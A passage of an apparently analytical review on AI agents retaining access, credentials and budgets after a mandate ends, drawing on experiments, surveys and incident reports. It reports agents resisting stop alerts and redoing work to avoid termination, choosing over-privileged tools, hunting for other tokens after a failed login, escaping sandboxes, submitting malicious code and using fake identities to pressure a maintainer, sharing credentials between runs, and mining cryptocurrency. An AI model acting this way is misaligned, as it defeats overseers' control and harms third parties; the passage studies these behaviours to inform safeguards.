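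The pattern also varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 showed a clear link between power-seeking and the number of turns, though hallucination may explain the link in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast showed no clear link.

The threat of termination resembles an owner's warning that it may not renew a mandate. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the threat by checking its pass rate and, when the rate was below 70 percent, going back to repair tasks it had failed. It wrote openly that it was doing this to stay above the threshold. A purchasing agent under similar pressure might reopen February's orders in March to improve its record, but only if it still had access to them after the February mandate ended.

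Azarm and colleagues also interrupted some tasks with a security alert that told the model to stop and included a code the model had received at the start. GPT-5.2 refused to stop in about 40 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of the alerts, arguing that somebody might have stolen the code. The researchers recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking. The suspicion had some basis, since the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages. But an agent may keep working after its owner sends a message ending its mandate, whereas the expiry of a grant doesn't depend on the agent's agreement.

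Ten short tasks are weak evidence of what would happen over months. A run could last at most 250 turns, and a key saved during the second task could be useful only in the eight tasks that followed. Every run also used the same tasks in the same order. If a model overstepped more often in the eighth task than in the second, the cause could be what it had kept from earlier tasks or the content of the eighth task. Azarm and colleagues suggest testing agents over days or weeks, so that control gained early has time to be useful.

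### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

SysAdmin's judges were told not to flag unnecessary use of administrator privileges where it was standard practice. Other experiments count such use and find much higher rates.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three standard tools and three that had more power than the task needed, and any of the six could complete it. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. A standard tool makes the change through the personnel system, which checks and records it. One of the more powerful tools writes directly to the employee database and bypasses those checks.

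The first call to each standard tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and the agent had five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a task as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three standard ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of tasks, a result that Parkinson and colleagues cite to argue for putting a price on access. The rates ranged from 2.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers.

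The category most relevant to carry-over comprises 91 tasks in which the powerful tools made a permanent or long-lasting change where a temporary one would do. Agents chose such a tool in about 29 percent of these tasks, averaged over the eleven models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had low rates overall, but unnecessarily lasting changes were the most common of the five kinds of excess in the study for both models, at 6.6 and 16.5 percent respectively.

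*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all 544 tasks on eight models in October and also tested two small Qwen models without the temporary errors. These two used a powerful tool in 8.1 and 6.1 percent of tasks, compared with 56.6 and 63.4 percent when the standard tools failed at first. Hoarding would not explain this difference, because the powerful tools would be just as useful later whether or not the standard tools failed at first. The models mostly seem to have used the powerful tools as another way to finish the task.

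This could cause trouble when a grant expires, because the agent's next request will fail and it may then try a more powerful tool that still works. The errors in these experiments were temporary and unrelated to permissions, so agents might react differently to a clear message that their access has ended. An owner would still be wise to withdraw the powerful tools first.

The new tests also provide a partial answer to whether agents respond to prices. In some runs, each tool's description stated whether it could read, write or administer, and gave it a cost from 1 to 10. The agent had no budget and paid nothing. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model:

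| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Costs | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use the least power necessary | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Showing the costs halved the rate in the first column but hardly changed the others. In one task, the model without cost information tried one standard tool before switching to a powerful one. When shown the costs, it tried all three standard tools and then still switched. When also given the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. Every standard tool would have worked on a second attempt, so the original measure misses many unnecessary uses of powerful tools. For Kimi K2.5, another large model, the rate was 18 percent by the original measure and 87 percent with later switches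 included.

Adding irrelevant information in the same format, such as each tool's response time, did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any of the eight models. The costs therefore had an effect because of the information they gave about power. But an agent that only sees a price may delay using a powerful tool and still use it later, which supports a budget that the agent can't ignore.

Rarely using powerful tools can also make an agent look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used them in the new tests, but without guidance it completed only 19.9 percent of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Stopping is safe, but the owner may respond to the unfinished tasks by giving the agent broader access.

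Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from choosing tools with more privileges than a task needs. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It greatly reduced harmful behaviour in a small Qwen model, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, lowering the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27 percent.

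### Convenience and unclear limits

Agents also choose excessive access when nothing has failed. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests involving email, online shopping and computer files. Many agents use "skills", written guides that explain how to do a type of job and list the permitted tools. The experiment ranked skills and tools on five levels of access, from observing to administering, and tested the models' choice of each separately. The models saw descriptions of the skills and tools but not their levels.

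In the first test, a model read a request and chose one of 20 skills. Across 600 requests, the failure rate ranged from 35.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7 percent for GPT-5.4. In most failures, the model chose a skill with more power than necessary.

In the second, the model received the right skill, with its limits written out, and chose from 56 to 62 tools. Over 1,543 requests, between 45.2 and 66.6 percent of answers failed, including some that were empty or unreadable. Excluding those, models chose tools they didn't need in 44 to 61 percent of cases.

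Models chose the wrong skill 3 to 17 percent of the time when the request made clear how much access the task required, but failed 75 to 87 percent of the time when it suggested a broader job than the user needed. The purchasing agent may therefore use more access if its owner asks it to "sort out our paper supplier" than if the owner asks for the current price of paper.

Convenience had a similar effect on the choice of tools. Broader tools often needed less information. For example, a narrow tool might require a folder's name, while a broader one could search everything without it. When a broader tool offered this kind of shortcut, failure rates were between 75 and 98 percent.

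These figures probably overstate the danger. Li and colleagues created requests with a tempting broader option, so the averages depend on how many of those they included. The second test also counted as excess any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even a read-only one. The models named their choices but didn't carry out the work, so the experiment shows a preference for broad access but doesn't show what they would still hold at the end of a mandate.

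### Data that stays after the task

An agent can also carry information from one mandate to the next. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 tasks with invented personal records. They decided in advance what information each task required and made sure the agent could finish with only that. In one task, the agent needs two laboratory results. It can request just those two fields, or use a single symbol to request the patient's entire record, including a home address and national identity number.

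All ten agents gathered sensitive data outside the task's scope. Llama-3.2-3B did so least often, in 6.77 percent of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 most often, in 51.95 percent. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to gather more unnecessary data. Llama-3.2-3B completed only 54 percent of its tasks, so its low rate of unnecessary gathering may partly reflect a lack of ability.

After each task, Zhang and colleagues disabled the agent's tools and asked a question meant to draw out the sensitive information. The question led to a disclosure in 79 to 93 percent of the tasks in which an agent had gathered out-of-scope data, depending on the agent. Withdrawing access at the end of the task would not have prevented these disclosures, because the data was already in the conversation. Agents sometimes disclosed sensitive information even when the test had detected no excess gathering, so the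 extra data may not have caused every disclosure.

Telling agents to avoid unnecessary data helps only partly. When five of the agents received this instruction, the rates at which they gathered such data fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, but each agent's rate stayed above half its original level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still gathered unnecessary data in 36 percent of tasks.

None of these results depends on an attacker. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 84.8 percent, but that is how often planted instructions succeeded. It shows how easily an outsider can misuse an agent's access, not how often the agent takes too much by itself.

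### Newer models and simulated businesses

The newest models may be more restrained. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's controlled tests, its Claude Mythos 5.2 model was less prone to escape its sandbox (a closed-off test environment). Such restraint would help an owner who overlooks a key at close-out, but the key would still work.

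There is less evidence about motives. In a system card covering the earlier Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the model's outputs. These actions served the user's task rather than a separate goal, which looks more like convenience than hoarding. A task can involve many outputs, so this percentage isn't comparable with the per-task rates in the experiments.

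Simulated businesses can test an agent over a much longer period than ten short tasks can. In Vending-Bench, one of the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an agent tries to make money running a simulated vending-machine business. The simulation tracks the agent's funds but counts a growing balance as success, so it can't distinguish an agent that runs the business well from one that keeps money it should have returned.

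A researcher could adapt such a simulation to test renewals over twelve monthly mandates, with the owner taking back the unspent cash each time. Telling agents about the next mandate in some runs of the same business but not in others would help to distinguish hoarding from untidiness. If agents left more behind when they expected to return, they would probably be saving it for later.

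## Field records and surveys: how access outlives the task

Evidence about how long access lasts also comes from field records and surveys. Cloud providers record each key's creation date, and companies' settings show what their automated programs are allowed to do. These records cover ordinary programs and employees as well as AI agents, and they rarely show which task the access was for. Surveys cover agents specifically, but their results depend on what respondents know or believe. Companies that sell security products publish much of both kinds of evidence, and they benefit when the problem looks large.

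### Unused permissions

Parkinson and colleagues show that excess access is common by citing findings that 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed and that accounts in several clouds used only 1 percent of their permissions. Both figures are old, and the first is less direct evidence than it sounds.

A workflow is a file that tells GitHub to run automated jobs, such as testing new code. The 99.8 percent figure comes from academic research published in 2022. The researchers used activity records from 2019 to July 2021 to find workflows in about 213,000 repositories. Only about 900 of the workflows set their own permissions. The rest relied on GitHub's default, which let them change the repository. The figure therefore measures how often developers left the default in place, and it includes workflows that needed to make changes.

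Later studies found lower rates. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined a few hundred workflows and found that 71.2 percent set no permissions. In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) classified 46.3 percent of 12,915 jobs from popular repositories as over-privileged while testing their own tool for restricting such jobs. The samples and definitions differ too much to show how much practice has improved.

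GitHub's jobs can also have standing access even though their credentials expire. Each job gets a token that stops working when the job ends, but the workflow file remains, and the next run gets a new token with the same permissions. A nightly job can therefore keep changing the repository for years.

The 1 percent figure comes from Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud permissions. That report drew on more than 500 risk assessments covering the Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* (2023). Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the share at 2 percent, based on 2023 data on 209 million accounts of people and programs in the clouds of customers using Microsoft's permission-management product. Microsoft considered half of the permissions high-risk.

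*Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*, from Sonrai Security, another security company, gives a somewhat lower figure for unused permissions, which also predates AI agents. None of these figures separates permissions that nobody needs from those that are rarely needed. The purchasing agent's company might cancel a large order only once in two years but would still want somebody to be able to do it.

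### Old keys and leaked keys

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) has more recent data on the age of keys. It examined thousands of organisations in September 2026, all customers of Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security. Among AWS user accounts with a working key, 30 percent had one that was over three years old, up from 20 percent in 2023. For Google Cloud's service accounts, which programs use, the share rose from about 17 to 29 percent. For applications registered with Entra, Microsoft's identity system, it fell from about 17 percent in 2024 to 13 percent.

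A key's age doesn't reliably show whether an agent has kept access it no longer needs. A three-year-old key would have outlasted 36 monthly mandates, but a program may still need it every day. And if the purchasing agent's software replaced its key every month without asking anyone, the agent would never lose access, even though its key was always new.

Some organisations are giving up permanent keys. Of those that connect GitHub's automated jobs to AWS, 54 percent now use only short-lived credentials, up from 37 percent in 2024. The share is 22 percent for Google Cloud and 5 percent for Microsoft's Azure.

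Keys can also keep working after they become public. *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* covers keys, passwords and other credentials that developers accidentally published on GitHub. Its publisher, GitGuardian, sells tools for finding such leaks. Of the credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70 percent still worked when it retested them in January 2025, and over 64 percent still worked in January 2026.

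GitGuardian also gives figures for secrets it found in later years:

| Year found | Still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

If owners cancelled leaked keys at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest ones would still work. The small differences suggest that owners cancel some keys soon after a leak and rarely cancel the rest later, although the groups may contain different kinds of keys.

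GitGuardian attributes this to companies' fear of breaking a program that still depends on the key. The same fear could arise when a mandate ends. The purchasing agent's owner might hesitate to delete its API key on March 31 if they don't know whether anything else uses it.

These percentages cover only secrets that GitGuardian could test, and it could not test 46 percent of the critical ones. They also don't show what happens to keys that stay private. A leak gives an owner an urgent reason to cancel a key, but some owners may never learn about it. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, so the problem already extends to software that agents use.

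### Agents that have stopped working but keep their access

The most direct records of agents' leftover access come from Arrakis Security's *2026 Autonomous Agents Threat Report*, which covers thousands of agents in the company's customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76 percent of the agents still switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44 percent had not run for 180 days. These idle agents still had their credentials and connections to company systems (Pogorelec, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, October 2026).

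The 180-day figure is the better sign of abandonment, because some agents run only once every three months. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned message from outside the company. Of all the agents, 19 percent had non-expiring keys or tokens in their settings.

These numbers don't measure how often companies fail to remove an agent. Arrakis counted agents that were still switched on, so its figures leave out any that a company had properly removed. Suppose a company stopped using 1,000 agents over several years and correctly removed 95 percent of them, leaving 50 dormant. If it currently uses 16 others, about 76 percent of the agents still switched on would be dormant.

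That would reassure the company about its procedure but not about the 50 agents. A company that creates more agents has more leftovers, so a 5 percent failure rate matters more if it starts a new agent for every mandate than if it reuses one for years.

### How people approve access, and how software remembers it

When a grant expires, somebody often has to decide whether to renew it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of requests from Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Parkinson and colleagues use this figure. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97 percent.

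Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or requests behind either percentage, and it used both to argue for a feature that replaces most requests with an automated check. That feature has been the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans since mid-August. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposed, so an owner might pay more attention to one monthly decision about a whole mandate than to hundreds of small requests.

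An experiment provides better evidence that people overlook dangerous requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. In each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after at least 50 requests. The automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

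Users can also stop requests for approval altogether. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some commands in advance. Some of these rules allow anything written in a particular programming language, which Anthropic considers almost the same as allowing every command. Sixty-two percent of users had either told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command or used a mode that skips the checks. These figures come from the product's records, so they don't depend on what users remember.

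Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that approvals in several coding agents remain valid across tasks and sessions. If a user approves a command for one job in March, the agent may still be able to run it in April.

Past approvals can become the basis for broader permissions. *Permission prompts*, an independent guide to Claude Code, describes a tool that searches a user's earlier sessions for safe commands that repeatedly triggered permission requests. The tool suggests a list of commands to allow, which the user can save for one project or for all of them. The guide recommends repeating this every few weeks. This saves time, but permissions accumulate unless the user also removes old ones.

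Claude Code's automated check suspends the broadest of these rules until the user switches to another mode. Narrower rules remain in force. An owner who wanted approvals to end with a mandate would have to clear the settings file as well as stop the agent.

### What companies say about their agents' accounts

Unlike a list of keys, a survey can show how companies organise access. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group. The survey received 228 responses from IT and security staff in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

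Respondents described the identity under which an agent typically acts:

| Identity | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application's or program's identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to 174 percent because respondents could choose more than one. The 43 percent with shared accounts and the 36 percent with dedicated identities can therefore overlap, and both figures are shares of respondents, not of agents. Online surveys of this kind rarely achieve a random sample, and even with one, the margin of error would be about six percentage points.

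Respondents may have been overconfident about stopping agents, given their other answers. Sixty-four percent were at least moderately confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. But a third didn't know how often their organisation replaced agents' credentials, and another 9 percent said it did so rarely or never. Seven percent reported no clear way to revoke an agent's access.

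The questions about revocation concerned emergencies, and a company that can stop a misbehaving agent in minutes might still forget to revoke the access of one that finished its work without trouble. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the identity-management company Oasis Security, came closer to covering routine removal. It found that 78 percent of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, according to Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released*.

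An owner also needs to know which agents exist. In a third survey, which Strata Identity (2026) commissioned from the alliance, only 21 percent of organisations kept a real-time inventory of active agents. According to Strata Identity, the alliance ran the survey in September and October 2025, before many of the current agents were available.

None of the records or surveys compares an agent's access before and after a renewal. Datadog can see when somebody created a key but not when the task that required it ended. In this data, a company that deliberately renewed the same key for three years would look just like one that had forgotten it. If a company created a new key each month and never deleted the old ones, it would have 12 working keys after a year, none of them more than a year old.

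### Other routes from temporary to permanent access

Permissions can widen as the work grows. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on agent permissions describes a team that gives an agent broad read access because its first job only involves reading. The team later grants write access so the agent can fix the problems it finds. This access is again broader than necessary, and the team never reviews the decision. Microsoft doesn't say how often this happens.

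If its mandate is renewed monthly, the purchasing agent might need write access in April to correct a supplier's address. If the company copies April's permissions into May's mandate, the agent keeps write access even if it only needs to read records in May. If the company does this at every renewal, the agent keeps all the access that any earlier task required.

Access granted for a trial can also outlast it. *Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026), written at the security company Akto, gives the example of a customer-service agent. For a two-week trial, its token had permissions copied from an existing program that could read every customer's record, though the agent needed to look up only one customer at a time. After the trial, the company kept the agent and never narrowed the token's permissions.

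Automatic renewal needs no new decision. GitHub's nightly jobs and the refresh tokens that keep renewing an agent's one-hour access both work this way. The software checks that the original arrangement still exists, but nobody has to confirm that the work is still necessary.

Shared accounts make access harder to remove. If five agents use one account, the company can't close it when one agent's mandate ends without stopping the other four. The company may not know which permissions the departing agent needed, so leaving them all in place is easiest. Over time, the account can accumulate every permission that any of its agents has ever needed. In Baron's survey, only 32 percent of organisations could very clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Without that distinction, it is harder to work out who still uses which permissions.

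Access can also outlive the task when the responsible employee leaves. If the person who issued the purchasing agent's mandate resigns on March 15, there may be nobody to make the decision on March 31. An expiring grant would end anyway, but standing access would continue. Arrakis's chief executive blames most leftover access on this lack of an owner, though the explanation isn't tested by the company's measurements.

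If an agent works under an employee's own identity, closing the account when the employee leaves would also stop the agent. That is good if the work is finished, but if colleagues still rely on the agent, they have a reason to keep the account open. The company would then have to deal with both the agent and a former employee's open account.

### Is unused access harmless?

Parkinson and colleagues note that excess access persists because most of the people and programs that hold it never use it. This lack of use could be a reason to leave the access in place. If only 1 or 2 percent of cloud permissions are in use, the vast majority of the rest must go long periods without causing trouble. Removing them takes work and can break something that needs a permission only occasionally.

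But past disuse doesn't reliably predict what an agent will do when its circumstances change. Anthropic describes a coding agent whose login failed partway through a task. Instead of asking the user for help, it began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. A token unused for months could have become useful at that point. Anthropic adapted the example from its internal log of incidents and doesn't say how often such searches occur.

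The experiments on tool choice suggested that the end of a mandate can create the same situation. If the purchasing agent is still running when its database access expires, a forgotten key from an earlier mandate would give it another way into the database.

Access that an agent never uses may also be available to someone else. An outsider could start some of the dormant agents that Arrakis found. Datadog describes long-lived credentials as one of the most common causes of publicly documented cloud breaches.

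The argument is more convincing for permissions that can do little damage, such as read access to a public price list. A count of unused permissions gives these the same weight as the ability to delete a company's records. A company could greatly improve its figures by removing 900 of 1,000 idle read permissions, yet keep the one administrator key that could restore them all.

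## Incident reports: overspent budgets, surviving keys and unplanned accounts

Incident reports can include details that a count of old keys omits, such as why someone granted the access, what went wrong and how it ended. They also help distinguish three causes that can create similar problems for an owner: an agent wasting money by mistake, an outsider stealing a credential, and an agent acquiring something that nobody gave it.

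### Agents that overspent

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents from 2023 to April 2026 in which users reported that an agent had cost far more than it should have. These are running costs, which arise because AI companies charge for the text a model reads and writes. The purchasing agent could stay within its $1,000 for supplies and still run up a large bill for its language model.

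Khan searched the public bug reports of agent projects on GitHub for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Each project had at least 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and either offered some kind of spending limit or had a user's report of runaway costs. He kept 110 of 167 candidates, made up of the 63 incidents, 28 cases where developers acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken, 14 requests for a limit and five unclear cases.

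Khan built the collection by searching for overruns, so it can't show how common they are, as he acknowledges. He also looked at 20 popular agent projects chosen without those search terms and found similar reports in 12 of them. This check was rougher, because only one person classified the reports and often read just the title and first comment.

Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause, including the 47 that aren't incidents:

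| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeating a failed step, often in a loop | 27 |
| Poor information about costs | 22 |
| Prompts that kept growing, so each call to the model cost more | 13 |
| Storage that multiplied costs | 13 |
| No overall spending limit in the software | 12 |
| Work passed to several helpers at once | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media that multiplied costs | 6 |

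A second person sorted the same entries and agreed only moderately with the first, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The order of the smaller groups therefore means little. The two agreed much better, at 0.84, on what type of report each entry was.

One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150, which is most of the money lost across the collected reports. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, which repeatedly tried to condense a long conversation. Claude Code's developers fixed that fault in two days, and developers of other projects fixed some of theirs within a day. A different fault stayed open for more than 13 months.

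Khan found no overrun that anyone had prevented before a user paid for it, but a collection of overruns would hardly contain one.

All eight causes were errors by agents or their software that used up the money, not cases of an agent keeping it for later. A loop could still continue into the next mandate. If the purchasing agent were stuck in one at midnight on March 31 and the company had already renewed its mandate, the agent would start April by wasting April's budget.

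### A budget that a program cannot copy

Khan proposes to fix this with a software library for Rust, a programming language that checks code unusually strictly before it can run. The library lets a program spend, split or hand over a budget but never duplicate it. If the code gives the same budget to two helpers, the program will not build.

Before each model call, the library also estimates the maximum cost and reserves that amount. If the budget can't cover the estimate, the library blocks the call. After a successful call, it returns the unused amount to the budget.

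Khan tested this with three helpers working at the same time on a budget of 60 units, which is less than a tenth of a cent. Each call actually cost 23 units, so the budget could cover two.

| Design | Budget | Calls made | Units spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, checked before each call and charged afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared budget, with the estimated cost reserved first | 60 | 1 | 23 |
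| Budget split three ways with the Rust library | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| The same split with a larger budget | 100 | 3 | 69 |

The first design exceeded its limit in all 30 trials because every helper checked the budget before any of them had spent anything. The others never exceeded it, but they were too restrictive. The second design estimated each call at 31 units, so it allowed only one call when two would have fitted. The third gave each helper 20 units, which was less than the estimate for a single call, so none of them could do anything. With the library's default settings, estimates are typically four to six times the actual cost.

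The second design was ordinary Python code with a lock, which makes helpers check the budget one at a time. It kept to the limit just as reliably as the Rust library. The library's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the lock. This benefit is narrow, and it isn't available to most of the projects in the collection, because they use Python. The estimates also fail for some models with billed hidden reasoning, because the program can't put an upper bound on that reasoning in advance.

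The library handles one part of renewal correctly, since any money left in a program's budget disappears when the program ends. But the budget exists only inside one running program. If the purchasing agent crashed on March 20 and the company restarted it with a new budget of $1,000, the library would have no record of what the agent had already spent. A ledger outside the agent, like the one Zhu and Wang designed to prevent double spending, would keep that record.

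### Tokens stolen from a sales chatbot

In August 2025, outsiders used stolen credentials to copy customer records from many companies. The credentials belonged to Drift, an AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its maker, Salesloft, let businesses connect it to Salesforce, a service for storing customer and sales records. Each connection relied on access tokens and refresh tokens, which could obtain new access tokens.

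The chatbot didn't misbehave, so the case provides no evidence about what AI agents choose to do. It does show what can happen when many owners leave standing access with one supplier. The main events come from Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, who investigated the theft at Google, and from Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, where the company posted its updates:

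- **March to June 2025:** The attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens.
- **August 8 to 18:** They used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce. On August 9, they also used Drift's tokens to read email in a small number of Google accounts.
- **August 20:** Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.
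- **August 28:** Google's investigators warned that any token connected to Drift might be compromised, whichever service it was for.
- **September 5:** Salesloft took Drift offline. It came back on September 16.

According to Larsen, quoted by the news site CyberScoop, Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected.

The tokens were so useful because they stood in for a login. *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025), from the security company Rapid7, explains that someone who holds one needs neither the password nor the code sent to an employee's phone. The thieves also had refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens alone would not have kept them out.

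Monthly mandates would not have protected a company that was using Drift at the time, because a grant running from August 1 to August 31 would have been valid throughout the theft. Expiry would have helped companies that had stopped using the chatbot before August but never disconnected it. Neither Larsen and colleagues nor Clari/Salesloft says how many such companies there were, so the 700 can't be treated as a count of them.

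Restricting where the tokens worked might have helped more. Drift's own traffic came from a known set of internet addresses, and Clari/Salesloft told customers to treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspicious. If Salesforce had accepted the tokens only from those addresses, copies used elsewhere would not have worked. Clari/Salesloft now recommends this kind of restriction to customers who connect its Clari product to Salesforce.

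Salesloft could quickly cancel the tokens it managed, and customers then had to log in again to reconnect Drift. This amounted to a forced renewal, since a company that no longer wanted the chatbot could leave it disconnected. Recovery was slower where customers had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys, because Salesloft could not revoke those keys and each customer had to cancel them at the other service.

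The attackers searched the copied data for a third group of credentials, which had never belonged to Drift: passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cancelling Drift's tokens on August 20 did not revoke these credentials. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to search their own records for exposed secrets and replace any they found.

A clawback list that covered only what a company granted its agent would miss credentials of this kind. If an employee had once pasted a cloud password into the supplier database, the purchasing agent could have read it in March. The password would still work after the agent's access ended on March 31, and the company would have to find and change it separately.

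### Accounts that test agents created

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has reported a case of agents acquiring something new themselves. In July 2026, it gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times. The agents had internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

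Agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations in ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

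Some of what the agents created outlasted the run that produced it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes one agent that left its GitHub login details publicly accessible, where other agents doing the same exercise could find them. The agent later added instructions on how they should work together. Other agents found the accounts and used them.

This is very close to carry-over between mandates. Each run was a separate assignment in its own isolated virtual machine, so anything saved there should have stayed there. But the accounts were on GitHub, where resetting the machine could not remove them. The comparison isn't exact. AISI describes the agents both as working at the same time and as following one another, so some of the runs probably overlapped. Also, nobody had reviewed the first agent's work and decided to issue another mandate.

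Most of the missing limits that AISI identified concerned what the agents could reach. AISI had no detailed controls on their internet use in this exercise, although it used such controls in all its other tests. It also had no monitoring system built to catch unauthorised actions during the runs, and a general security alert revealed the problem only on July 28, three days after it began. The agents were not told to leave real people alone. In several runs, a mistake in the task description led them to believe that no permitted solution existed, but some agents took unauthorised actions even when the description was correct.

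If a purchasing agent behaved this way in the first week of March, an end date would come too late. The company would need to stop it from opening accounts without approval, or at least learn about each new account when the agent opened it.

AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the accounts had to be dealt with separately. GitHub suspended the account an agent had created, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes, and worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. A small company with an unwanted account at a cloud provider may not get the same help. AISI could trace the accounts only because it had kept detailed records of what its agents did.

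### Did the agents know the accounts were real?

AISI believes the agents did all this to complete the exercise, and found no sign that they wanted accounts or influence for any other reason. Still, leaving login details for other agents goes further than the untidiness in most of the experiments on tool choice, because the agent deliberately made the account available for later use.

A possible excuse is that the agent thought everyone it dealt with was part of the simulation. In its written reasoning, it judged at one point that GitHub was probably real, according to iTnews, but it seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the simulation.

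Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by recreating the exercise in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 again often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a sincere mistake doesn't explain all of the behaviour. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

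In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Leftover accounts need closing whatever the agent's motive, but whether to renew its mandate depends on that motive. If a badly written task led the agent to open an account, the owner could correct the task and renew, but a clearer task would not be enough if the agent would have opened the account anyway.

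### Computing power diverted to cryptocurrency

A research team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported that an agent in training had diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Mining means running calculations that a cryptocurrency's network rewards with new coins. The agent used capacity that was already available to it, so it did not need to acquire more computers, and nobody stole a credential.

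A per-mandate budget could easily miss this. If an owner allows 100 hours of computing and the agent uses 80 for its task and 20 for mining, the total is what the owner approved. The owner would need to limit what the computers may run, or check the work done against the hours used.

Mining also converts computing hours, which can lapse on March 31 if unused, into coins that remain available to whoever holds the wallet's key. If only the agent had that key, its owner could shut down every machine and still be unable to recover the coins. Paying a cloud provider in advance with money that is about to lapse carries a similar risk, but in that case a company keeps the account and could agree to a refund.

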